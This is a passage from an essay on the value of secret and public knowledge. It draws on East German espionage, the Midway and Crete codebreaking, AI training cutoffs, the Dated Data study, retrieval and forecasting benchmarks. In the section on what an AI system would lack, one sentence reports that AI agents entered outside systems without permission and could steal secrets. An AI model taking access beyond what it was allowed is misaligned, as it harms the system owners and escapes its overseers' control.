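| Furthest behind | −0.032 (not distinguishable from zero) |

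They think engineers in the stronger sectors were better able to use the information, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. This is plausible, but the sectors closest to West Germany, such as mining, energy and food, also received the fewest reports for their size. If the first few reports in any sector are the most useful, the same pattern would appear even if all the engineers were equally able.

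The Soviet experience supports the first explanation. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), the Soviet Union repeatedly struggled to fit stolen technology into its industry, and its acquisitions often led to dead ends. Stolen manuals also could not fix East German firms' weak market incentives to innovate or the embargo that kept them from freely buying Western machines.

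Other countries may gain either more or less from theft than East Germany did, because most economies today are not centrally planned, few face an embargo on that scale, and spies now steal files over computer networks.

### Stolen designs for advanced weapons

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that rising states have largely lost the "advantage of backwardness". Scholars of international relations use this term for a rising state's ability to catch up cheaply by copying the leader's weapons, which they have often assumed it has. In the early 20th century, imperial Germany built battleships comparable to HMS Dreadnought, Britain's revolutionary big-gun ship. A century later, China was still struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite globalisation and cyber espionage.

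The complexity of a modern fighter makes it harder to copy because its parts have to work together almost perfectly. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis give the example of a jet engine with a 0.1% probability of failure, which they consider unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the risk on each flight, an aircraft would have a 63% chance of losing its engine at least once in 1,000 flights. A blueprint may show the shape of a turbine blade but not how to make thousands of blades that reliable.

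Some of that knowledge is tacit, so it isn't in any file. An article in War on the Rocks quotes former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

The political scientist Robert Farley gave a strong reply in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He accepts the argument for the most advanced systems, which draw on a wide range of industries. But much of the military technology that spreads between countries is easier to master, and he doubts that the Gillis' argument applies to cruise missiles, for example. A country can threaten a rival without copying its best aircraft, because enough ordinary missiles could destroy the runways those aircraft need.

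The choice of cases is also open to doubt, because Germany already had excellent shipyards and steelworks when it set out to match the Dreadnought, while China began work on stealth fighters with a much weaker aircraft industry. Some of the difference in their success may therefore be due to the countries rather than the weapons. If so, China's difficulties should ease as its industry improves, whereas by the Gillis' argument each new generation of weapons should be harder to copy than the last.

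### What an AI system would lack

To use a secret document, someone has to notice that it matters, understand it, and have the equipment, materials and skilled people to act on it. East Germany held many secret documents but was short of almost everything else it needed to use them. An AI system trained mostly on public text, by contrast, would lack the documents but would be unusually good at reading any it was given.

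In 1988 the Stasi received 15,658 items. Its staff graded some on arrival and typically took about four months to grade the others. A capable AI system could read a year's intake in a small fraction of that time and compare it with the published literature of every field. If most of the value lay in a few exceptional reports, finding them quickly would be very useful. The system might also explain a stolen process to engineers who could not have understood it alone.

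Glitz and Meyersson's data do not show why East Germany's weakest sectors gained so little from the stolen material, so it is unclear how much an AI system would have helped them. It might have made a large difference if their engineers misunderstood the material, but very little if they understood it and lacked suitable machines, since it could not have supplied a factory.

The answer also depends on whom the system works for. A chipmaker with modern plants and experienced staff may lack only a competitor's process data, so an AI system that obtained those data could make the firm more productive within months. A group with no plant could not make the chips even if the system gave it the same data. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered outside systems without permission, so AI systems could also steal secrets.

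Some secrets can be used without a factory. A stolen computer program runs on any suitable computer, and the drug companies' protein structures would improve a rival's model as soon as the rival trained on them. A competitor's sealed bid is even easier to use, since anyone who learns the figure can immediately offer a lower one. Codebreakers sometimes learn the date and place of an attack, which a commander can use at once if he has forces to send.

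## Knowledge of enemy plans at Midway and Crete

In two battles of the Second World War, codebreakers learned the enemy's plans in advance and warned the defending commander. Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the American Pacific Fleet, used the warning to win the Battle of Midway in June 1942. General Bernard Freyberg, commander of the Allied troops on Crete, had a similar warning in May 1941 but lost the island in less than two weeks. The date and place of an attack are subjective secrets, so comparing the two battles helps show how much such a secret is worth and what else a commander needs to benefit from it.

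### What the Americans could read before Midway

Midway is an atoll more than 1,000 miles northwest of Honolulu. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to capture it and destroy the American fleet when it came to defend the atoll. His staff arranged much of the operation by radio, in a code the Americans called JN-25.

To disguise a message, a Japanese clerk looked up each word in a code book, which gave a five-digit number, and then added a second number from a table. If the number for "carrier" were 31203 and the next number in the table were 45183, he would send 76386. The Japanese used the same tables repeatedly, so codebreakers who compared many messages could gradually work out the added numbers and then the words. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the codebreakers could read only 10% to 15% of the code, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

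By late May 1942, American codebreakers could read more of the messages, but still well under half. According to *A Priceless Advantage* (Parker, 2017), an official history first published in 1993, Nimitz estimated that American listeners were picking up 60% of the messages they could have intercepted and that codebreakers were decoding 40% of those, or about a quarter of the total.

American codebreakers pieced the Japanese plan together from routine messages. In one, the Japanese asked for weather reports because their carriers would attack from the northwest. Others gave the target as "AF". Codebreakers in the Pacific had identified AF as Midway in March, partly because the Japanese used names beginning with A for American places. Some officers in Washington disagreed and suggested Samoa, Hawaii or the West Coast.

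In the best-known story of the battle, the Americans tricked the Japanese into confirming that AF was Midway. They told the base by undersea cable to radio an uncoded complaint that it was short of fresh water. On 22 May codebreakers in Melbourne published a Japanese message reporting that AF had enough water for only two weeks. Parker found no direct evidence that anyone had planned the trick. Planned or not, the Japanese message ended the argument over AF, although Nimitz had already accepted that it was Midway.

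The date took longer to find because the Japanese enciphered dates separately. The Hawaii office, under Commander Joseph Rochefort, solved that cipher on 25 May and correctly predicted attacks on the Aleutian Islands on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June. On 27 May the Japanese changed the main cipher, and the Americans could read almost nothing sent after that. They had to rely on older messages, direction finding and the pattern of who was calling whom. They did not discover before the battle that Yamamoto himself was following the carriers with a large force of battleships.

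### Nimitz's decisions

Nimitz recalled his carriers from the South Pacific. *Yorktown* arrived damaged from an earlier battle and sailed again after three days of repairs. Nimitz sent all three carriers towards Midway to wait for the Japanese and reinforced the submarine and aircraft patrols around the atoll.

Nimitz also used what he had learned to keep the Japanese from finding out where his ships were. They planned to refuel seaplanes from a submarine at a remote reef and then fly over Pearl Harbor to see which ships were there. He had the reef patrolled. The submarine's captain found an American ship anchored in the lagoon, and the Japanese cancelled the flight. In the Coral Sea, two American ships sent false radio traffic that convinced Japanese listeners a carrier force was still there.

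Other commanders doubted the warning. General Delos Emmons, who commanded the army in Hawaii, argued that Nimitz should prepare for what the Japanese could do, including an attack on Oahu, rather than for what they seemed to intend. Nimitz assigned an officer to argue against the intelligence at every opportunity, but the officer never found enough reason to change the plan. Emmons later apologised for his doubts.

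In Alaska, Rear Admiral Robert Theobald received an accurate forecast that the Japanese were heading for the western Aleutians. He thought it was a deception and kept his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak, far to the east. The Japanese occupied Attu and Kiska without a naval battle.

### How much of the victory came from codebreaking

The Japanese had many more ships in the whole operation, but Yamamoto had spread them across the North Pacific. Parker's figures show how different the balance was near Midway on 4 June:

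| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warships and submarines in the whole operation | 129 | 73 |
| Carriers near Midway | 4 | 3 |
| Escorts near Midway | 17 | 22 |
| Aircraft near Midway | 246 | 344 |

The American aircraft include 110 based on the atoll. Japan lost all four carriers and a heavy cruiser, while the United States lost *Yorktown* and a destroyer.

Nimitz gave communications intelligence a "major share of the credit for the victory at Midway". It explains why three American carriers were nearby and why the Japanese didn't expect them, but not what happened once the fleets met. The American torpedo squadrons lost nearly all their aircraft without scoring a hit. *Enterprise*'s dive-bombers were running low on fuel when their leader saw a lone Japanese destroyer, followed its course and found the enemy carriers. These planes and *Yorktown*'s then wrecked three of the carriers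 in about five minutes. The historian Raymond Carr thinks the battle could have gone either way.

Japanese mistakes also contributed to the American victory. Yamamoto's radio analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent and suspected that an American force was at sea. Yamamoto did not tell his carriers, perhaps because he refused to break radio silence. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who reconstructed the battle from Japanese records in *Shattered Sword* (2005), also blame the Japanese plan for scattering the fleet. In their account, repeated American attacks that morning kept the carriers' crews too busy to prepare their own strike, so even the failed attacks contributed to the victory. They reject the older claim that the carriers were within five minutes of launching that strike.

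### What Freyberg knew about Crete

Germany conquered mainland Greece in April 1941 and then prepared to take Crete with parachute troops. The German air force enciphered its orders with Enigma machines and sent them by radio. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read some of these messages, and the British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. On 13 May they sent Freyberg a long summary of the German plan.

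Historians have praised this summary as one of the best warnings a general ever received. Lenihan (2016), in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, checked it against the archives and found it much less accurate than that:

| | Forecast of 13 May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | The airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion | The same, along with the area around Canea |
| Size of the invasion | 30,000 to 35,000 men | About 22,000 |
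| Troops coming by sea | 10,000, with about 12 transport ships | Two battalions in small boats, which the Royal Navy stopped |
| Date | Preparations complete on 17 May | 20 May |

The targets came from the decrypts, but much of the rest was guesswork by British intelligence officers, who did not tell Freyberg which parts were guesses. He learned the date only from a later signal, on 19 May.

About 42,000 Allied troops were waiting for the Germans, who suffered more than 1,800 casualties on the first day and came close to failing. But during the night, New Zealand troops withdrew from the hill above Maleme airfield because they wrongly believed they were too weak to hold it. The next day, German transport planes began landing at the airfield, about 20 an hour. Beevor claims in *Crete* that if a single platoon had still been in place by the airfield that morning, the German commander, General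 Kurt Student, would have been forced to admit defeat.

Freyberg had more men than the attackers, and *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete* (Richter, 2013) points out that he also had heavy weapons. But the Germans controlled the air, and Allied communications were so poor that Freyberg did not learn what had happened at Maleme until the next day. Student, in Athens, was better informed about the fighting. The New Zealand official history, republished online by NZETC, adds that Crete had had seven commanders in a short time, none with clear instructions or an effective force.

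### Whether Freyberg misread the warning

Antony Beevor and some other British historians argue that Freyberg misunderstood Ultra and worried too much about an invasion by sea. On 21 May a signal led him to expect a landing that night, and these historians say he therefore delayed the counter-attack that might have retaken Maleme. German boats did approach the island that evening, and the Royal Navy destroyed them about 18 miles off the coast. NZHistory's *The Controversies* accepts that Freyberg made serious tactical errors, including leaving the ground west of Maleme unguarded, but considers the misread signal too simple an explanation for the counter-attack's failure.

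Freyberg's son Paul gave a different explanation in *The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter to the magazine The Spectator. He wrote that his father had understood the threat to the airfields and wanted to move troops there from the beaches, but that General Archibald Wavell, his father's superior in Cairo, refused because commanders were not allowed to act on Ultra alone. If the Germans had noticed British troops moving to the right places, they might have changed their ciphers. According to Paul Freyberg, Wavell replied that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than endanger the secret.

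General Freyberg may well have received an order not to redeploy, but this is not proven. His son Paul had a letter from Wavell showing that the general knew the true source of the intelligence and had orders not to mention it to anyone else on Crete. Paul's evidence for Wavell's refusal was what his father told him more than twenty years later. An official inquiry after the battle did mention another plan for defending Maleme that the general never carried out. But Bennett, a historian who wrote some of the signals to General Freyberg, found no evidence that the previous British commander in Greece had faced such a ban. That commander had used Ultra without inventing another source for it. General Freyberg himself sent his troops a close paraphrase of the summary on 16 May.

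Lenihan doubts that Ultra mattered much. The British had planned to defend the same airfields before the codebreakers sent anything about Crete, so the decrypts mostly confirmed what the defenders were already doing. He concludes that the battle would have gone the same way without them. This may be too strong, because Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought Ultra had at least helped the defenders inflict heavy losses on the Germans.

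More useful intelligence was available on Crete. An Australian radio unit was intercepting German reports from the fighting around Maleme, mostly unencrypted, and these must have described how badly the Germans were doing on the first night. Freyberg did not have enough trained staff to make sense of them. An AI system with the intercepts in its context could probably have summarised them within minutes, although someone would still have had to get the summary to the troops on the hill.

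### Keegan's argument and the replies

The military historian John Keegan used both battles in *Intelligence in War* (2003) to argue that foreknowledge rarely wins without force. The Christian Science Monitor's *007 is cool, but overrated* quotes his view that "Only force finally counts." Michael Warner's CIA review of the book, also titled *Intelligence in War*, quotes his claim that "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge." In Keegan's account, intelligence made the battle of Midway possible but did not decide it, and the Germans won on Crete because their soldiers would rather die together than lose.

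Elder (2006), in *Intelligence in War*, replies that smaller forces have repeatedly won because their leaders had accurate intelligence. In the Los Angeles Times' *A fight between spies and might*, the strategist Edward Luttwak calls Keegan's overall argument wrong or at least greatly exaggerated. He argues that a small amount of force can achieve a lot with a deep enough understanding of the enemy.

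Hinsley thought the relationship between intelligence and force varied from battle to battle. In the London Review of Books' *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945*, he compared the summer and autumn of the 1942 Egyptian campaign. In the summer, General Claude Auchinleck's army was weaker than Erwin Rommel's, and a small amount of Ultra was crucial in keeping Rommel out of Cairo. By the autumn there was far more Ultra, but it had little influence on the second battle of Alamein because General Bernard Montgomery's army was clearly stronger than Rommel's.

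Keegan is right that intelligence alone cannot sink a ship, but Nimitz had carriers at Midway only because he knew from decrypts where to send them. Without the decrypts, the carriers might have been in the South Pacific or guarding Oahu, where their crews' courage could not have helped defend Midway.

### What a secret is worth to a defender

The value of a secret depends on the force available to act on it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an enemy will attack one of three targets, each equally likely, and the defender can guard only one. The defender wins with probability p if it guards the right target and loses otherwise.

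Without the secret, the defender has a 1/3 chance of being in the right place, so its chance of winning is p/3. Knowing the secret raises that chance to p, a gain of 2p/3.

If the defender is strong enough to win 90% of the time when it meets the attack, the secret raises its overall chance from 30% to 90%. If it has too few forces and would win only 10% of the time, the secret raises its chance from about 3% to 10%. A third defender might have enough troops to guard all three targets at once:

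| Defender's strength | Chance of winning without the secret | Chance with the secret | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak even for one target | 3% | 10% | 7 |
| Strong enough for one target | 30% | 90% | 60 |
| Strong enough for all three | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Nimitz was in the middle row. Montgomery at Alamein was close to the bottom row, since he could expect to win anyway. Freyberg is harder to place. Some of his troops were already near the right targets. If his son is right, he could not move the others, so knowing the enemy's plans could not change where he put them and had no value for that decision.

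The date matters in the same way. Suppose the attack could come in any of three ten-day periods and the defending fleet has enough fuel to stay at sea for only one of them. A strong defender who knows neither the target nor the date has a 1/9 chance of meeting the attack, and so a 10% chance of winning. Knowing the target raises the chance of winning to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 90%.

Doubtful intelligence can still be worth using. If a report is right about the target 80% of the time, a strong defender who follows it wins 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Following the report is better than guessing whenever it is right more than a third of the time. A successful deception would be worse than no report, because it would always send the defender to the wrong place. Real targets also differ in importance. Losing Oahu would have been a much greater disaster than losing Midway, so Emmons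 had another good reason to demand strong evidence before leaving Oahu less protected.

### Why general reading was not enough

American naval officers knew a great deal about Japanese ships, Pacific geography and the history of war at sea, but they could not work out from this where Yamamoto would attack. Before the decrypts became clear, senior officers variously expected him at Oahu, in the South Pacific or off the West Coast. All of these were reasonable guesses, because Japan could have chosen any of them. More reading could have improved the officers' list of possible targets, but it would not have shown them which one Japan had chosen.

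On Crete the targets were easier to work out. In November 1940 the British brigadier in command expected an airborne attack on Suda Bay, the main harbour, with landings at the same three airfields. Beevor told the interviewer Laurence Rees that the brigadier had identified every drop zone the Germans later used. Airborne invaders needed an airfield, and the island had few. An AI system trained on public text could probably have made the same forecast from a map.

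In November 1940, neither the brigadier nor such a system could have worked out the date of the invasion, because none had been set. Hitler did not order the invasion until April 1941, and his commanders then postponed it several times.

Once the codebreakers had some secret information, general knowledge helped them interpret it. When one Japanese ship requested charts by number, officers in Washington identified most of them as charts of Hawaiian and Alaskan waters. A model trained on a wide range of text would be good at this kind of work, but only if it had the intercepted message. Armed forces have begun to run such models on classified networks.

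### How quickly the secrets expired

Rochefort's office found the date of the Midway attack ten days before the battle. The Japanese request for weather reports had taken about eight days to translate. If the codebreakers had needed two more weeks to find the date, their answer would have been correct but would have come after the battle.

British intelligence first expected the Germans to invade Crete on 17 May, then thought a 48-hour delay was likely, and finally settled on 20 May. A commander who received only the first forecast would have prepared for the wrong day, even if that forecast had matched German plans at the time.

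Once the fighting started, plans changed within hours. On the night of 20 May, after the disastrous first day, Student decided to gamble on Maleme. One of his officers there read the new orders at 4 a.m. and feared that a counter-attack would wipe out his battalion before help arrived. British warnings that Maleme was now the main objective began just after midnight the following night, about a day too late. The British summary of 13 May was no help because Student had not yet made this decision.

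The ability to read the enemy's messages stays useful much longer than any one plan, so governments protect it more carefully. On 7 June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan for Midway in advance. The plan was no longer useful by then, but the Japanese could have learned from the story that their code was insecure. Two months later, sooner than the Americans expected, they changed their main naval cipher. Navy codebreakers blamed the newspaper, though Parker says nobody knows whether the Japanese realised that the Americans had broken the code.

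## Training cutoffs and stale knowledge

The warnings about Midway and Crete lost their value within days, as commanders carried out or changed their plans. Published facts go out of date too. Companies change their prices, parliaments amend tax laws, and someone edits Wikipedia about every two seconds, but a model's parameters do not change after its training ends.

### Why a model's knowledge stops

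The world keeps changing while developers build a model. They have to collect most of the text before they can train on it, and they also filter it and remove duplicates. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict tokens, then takes weeks or months. Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant, and safety testing follows.

The table shows the delay for several recent models. The delay runs from the last day of the stated cutoff month, so it could be up to a month longer where the developer gives only a month. The cutoffs come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Opus 4.5*, and three Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The Gemini release dates come from Google's developer changelog.

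| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 112 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 135 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 155 |

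A higher version number doesn't guarantee newer knowledge. Google released three Flash models in six weeks with the same stated cutoff, so each was further out of date at release than the one before.

People keep using a model long after its release. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering GPT-6 Astra on 8 September 2026 and will not withdraw it before 8 September 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. By then the model's stated training cutoff will be more than 16 months old.

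Sixteen months of staleness does the most damage to a model's knowledge of people's choices and circumstances, and very little to its knowledge of nature. If a company has a 10% chance of replacing its chief executive in any given year, the name a model learned has about a 13% chance of being wrong after 16 months (1 − 0.9^(16/12)). If the company has an even chance of changing a particular price each quarter, the old price has a more than 97% chance of being wrong. The critical mass of uranium-235 would be the same as before.

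### Why the stated date misleads

Developers use the word "cutoff" for different things. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* defines the training data cutoff as the end of the whole range of data, and the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Opus 4.5, these were August 2025 and May 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were July 2025 and January 2025, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*.

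Anthropic's developer pages give a cutoff date of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, gives only the later date of July 2025. Someone who relied on the help page could expect the model to know about the spring of 2025, when its knowledge of those months was thin. The problem may be smaller for Claude Opus 5, since Anthropic puts both dates in May 2026.

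Google DeepMind warns of a much bigger gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model's stated cutoff is March 2026, but in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025, like the rest of the Gemini 3 family. In those domains it would have been 19 months behind at release. This gap would be expected if Google had added newer material to an older model, but the model card doesn't give the cause.

OpenAI gives a single cutoff date for GPT-6 Astra, 30 April 2026, but its training summary lists some data from as late as August. Astra was therefore four months out of date at release if counted from the stated cutoff, or four weeks if counted from its latest data.

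A model's knowledge is thin near its cutoff partly because people take time to write about events. A crawl that ends a week after an election collects only a week of news reports about it, but years of analysis, court rulings and passing references about an election held in 2022. The model therefore trains on far more text about the earlier election, even though both fall before the cutoff.

### Testing models on old versions of Wikipedia

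In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measure how old a model's knowledge of a source is by finding the version of the source that the model matches most closely. They call that version's date the effective cutoff. They give the example of a person who asks a model for tax advice. If the developer advertises a 2023 cutoff but the model's knowledge of the tax code matches the 2022 version, the advice may be wrong and the person has no reason to suspect it.

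The researchers took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and downloaded a version of each from every month between April 2016 and April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicted the first 512 tokens of each version. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all N tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

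Suppose a town elects a new mayor, and one word changes in a sentence of its Wikipedia article. A model gives the old sentence's four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, for a perplexity of about 1.9. In the new sentence, the last token, the new mayor's name, has a probability of only 0.05, which raises the perplexity to about 3.2, so the model's knowledge of the town matches the old version better.

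A single sentence is weak evidence, so Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements and averaged the rest across all the articles for each month. Typical perplexity differs between models, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The month at 0 is the effective cutoff. If the curve has a broad low stretch and no sharp minimum, they advise reading the cutoff as a range of dates.

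As a check, they ran a similar test on *New York Times* articles, which newspapers publish once and then mostly leave alone. Here three older models did as their documentation would suggest, and predicted articles less well from early 2020, when their web data ended. The trouble appeared with Wikipedia, which exists in many versions:

| Model | Newest relevant data in the corpus | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
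|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | Wikipedia copy from March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | Web pages from February 2023 | About January 2020 |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia copy from March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model matched articles from almost four years earlier. A larger model would not have fixed this, since small and large models had the same effective cutoff in both families that the researchers tested at several sizes, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA.

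### Old copies and missed duplicates

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of the models' training data for copies of the 5,000 articles. They matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled and discarded any match where more than about a fifth of the text differed.

One cause was old text in new crawls. A crawler saves what is on the web the day it visits, and much of that was written long before. Many websites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawl from 2023 can contain versions of an article going back to 2016. In RedPajama's corpus, more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. If 80 of 100 copies of a page list the previous mayor, and nothing else distinguishes the copies, a model trained on them will give the previous mayor's name a probability of roughly 80%.

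These copies are hard to avoid. FalconRW's developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but the articles still got in through other websites.

The other cause was that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, was imperfect. The software developers use for this misses copies that a person would recognise at once. The researchers found near-identical articles that differed only in how their citations were numbered. In C4, a widely used corpus made from a single crawl in April 2019, the filter should have kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but two documents with the same passage survived because their spacing differed.

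Better deduplication only partly solves the problem of stale knowledge. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, which is largely why Pythia's effective cutoff was so sharp. When the developers trained another version of Pythia on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies, the effective cutoff moved earlier. Deliberately repeating the newest version of a source may therefore do more to keep a model current than removing repeats at random.

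The method has weaknesses. Perplexity measures familiarity with wording, and an article's wording can change a lot while its facts stay the same. The most edited articles are also the most likely to exist in many conflicting versions, so the gap may be smaller for an obscure page that nobody has edited since 2018. All the models in the study date from early 2024 or before. Anthropic still lists deduplication among the steps it takes with its current models, but doesn't give the details outsiders would need to judge how well it works.

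Bowen Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by asking questions whose answers change from year to year. Llama 2, a Meta model with training data up to 2022, mostly gave answers that had been right around 2019. Training it to prefer 2022 answers raised its accuracy for that year by as much as 62% in relative terms. The newer facts must often have been in its parameters already, even though it gave older answers by default. This is more hopeful than Cheng's finding, because a fact already in the parameters is much easier to recover than one that is absent.

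A model also cannot reliably estimate how old its information is. It has no clock, so it has today's date only if the software puts the date in its context. Its only record of when its training data ended is what its developers provide. Even with both dates, it must still infer that a chief executive named in its training data may have left, and then search for the current one.

### Bringing a model up to date

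Training a new model from scratch every few weeks would be the most thorough remedy for stale knowledge, but it would be far too expensive. Developers can instead continue training an existing model on recent text. This costs much less, but what the model has already learned can weaken the effect of the new text, and further training can damage older knowledge that is still correct.

Some researchers try to edit single facts in a trained model. Kevin Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that they could locate the part of a model that most influenced its recall of a fact, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and change the parameters there so that the model placed the tower in Rome. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested in 2023 whether such edits also changed the model's answers about related facts. An edit that changes a country's prime minister, for example, should also change the answer to "Who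 is the prime minister's husband?", but the editing methods often failed to make such changes. Stating the new fact in the model's context worked better.

Retrieval, the usual remedy for stale knowledge, works the same way. It requires the model to rely on the text it is given over what it learned in training. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested six leading models on more than 1,200 questions on topics such as drug doses and Olympic records. They supplied documents with the questions and altered the answer in some of them. When a model would have answered correctly on its own but the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the wrong answer was wildly implausible or when the model had higher confidence in its initial answer.

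This willingness to defer is mostly useful when a model's knowledge is stale, because it lets the model accept that a country has a new president, for example. But it also leads models to repeat a false drug dose. When a document conflicts with a model's training data, the model cannot easily tell whether the world has changed or the document is wrong. Dates and a second source help. Current models may well handle such conflicts better than those of 2024.

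### When publishers close their pages

Web search can only find what somebody has published, so it would not have found Yamamoto's plan. It also depends on publishers allowing crawlers to access their sites. A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to ask developers not to crawl its site. Compliance is voluntary, but many developers say they respect these requests. Publishers can also block crawlers by technical means.

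The newspaper test by Cheng and colleagues stops in July 2020 because Common Crawl had removed *New York Times* articles from its recent archives over copyright concerns and no longer collects them. A model trained on those archives would lack the newspaper's articles but could still learn the news from the many sites that repeat it.

Many websites besides the *Times* restricted AI crawlers. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind C4 and found that such restrictions had spread quickly within a single year. Robots.txt files fully barred AI crawlers from at least 5% of the text in C4, and from at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

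Actively maintained sites have the freshest information and are the most likely to block AI crawlers, since abandoned pages rarely have anyone to update their robots.txt. Blocking could therefore make a training corpus older as well as smaller, and push effective cutoffs further behind the stated ones. Blocking affects retrieval less if publishers allow search crawlers but block training crawlers, as many have a commercial reason to do, or if developers pay for access.

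### Models trained only on old text

Stale knowledge is usually a defect, but some researchers create it on purpose. Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text. Each model has a different cutoff, from 1913 to 1946. A newer and larger model, talkie, uses English text from before 1931.

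Models trained only on text from before a given date could test how much a reasoner can infer from the record available then. Researchers could ask a model with a 1913 cutoff for a theory of gravity that agrees with everything physicists knew at the time, and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would be a fairer test of Yudkowsky's claim than three frames of a falling apple, because the model would have the same literature as Einstein.

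The results so far are much more modest. The developers of talkie showed it examples of Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write short programs. It managed a few very simple ones, but did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web. This shows that a model can learn something new from its context, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can make discoveries, since the examples supplied the essential idea.

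If a small model failed to find general relativity, that would not settle much either, because the cause could be the model or the evidence. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, and was trained on 80 billion tokens, less than 1% of what OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody can train a 1913 model on 10 trillion tokens, because too little text survives from before 1913.

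If a model passed the relativity test, its training data would need careful checking for later material, the opposite of the problem that Cheng found. Even a few sentences about curved space would spoil the test. A scanned book from 1905 may include an introduction from 1960, and a library catalogue may give the wrong year. The developers of talkie acknowledge that some knowledge of later events got past their filters.

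There is less reason to expect a model to predict events that depend on people's decisions. A model with a 1939 cutoff might well predict that Germany would probably attack in the west, as many people did at the time. But it could not predict the date, because Hitler postponed the attack many times before it began in May 1940.

### Forecasting from public news

Forecasting tournaments avoid leaked answers by asking about events that have not happened yet. This is safer than testing a model on events just after its stated cutoff. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra on news from June 2026, for instance, could not be sure it had never seen the answers, because some of its data dates from August.

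Most tournaments use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of forecasts by models and people. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, scored 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, did worse, scoring 0.101. Based on the trend at that time, the institute expected models to catch up around November 2026. In summer 2025, a system from the British startup Mantic finished eighth against hundreds of human entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament.

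Those models are now old, so the remaining gap between models and superforecasters has probably narrowed. But superforecasters also work from public information. A model that equals them reads the news about as well as the best human readers, on questions such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates or a government will fall. For those questions, forecasters can usually draw on polls, past frequencies and what officials tell reporters.

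Forecasters have much less evidence about a well-kept secret, and forecasting well then largely means not being too confident. In May 1942, even an excellent forecaster with access to every American newspaper could only have divided the probability sensibly among the targets that American officers were already debating.

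## AI systems inside companies

Forecasters who rely on public news have little information when a company keeps its plans secret. The company's staff know far more, and many companies now let AI systems search the email, files and code where staff have written down some of what they know. What these systems can learn depends partly on how much of a company's knowledge is written down. Economists have debated a version of this question since the 1940s.

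### Hayek's argument against central planning

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to run an economy efficiently, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the heads of many people. He was answering economists who thought a central board could do it with enough information. He accepted that if one mind had all the relevant facts, the rest would be a problem of logic.

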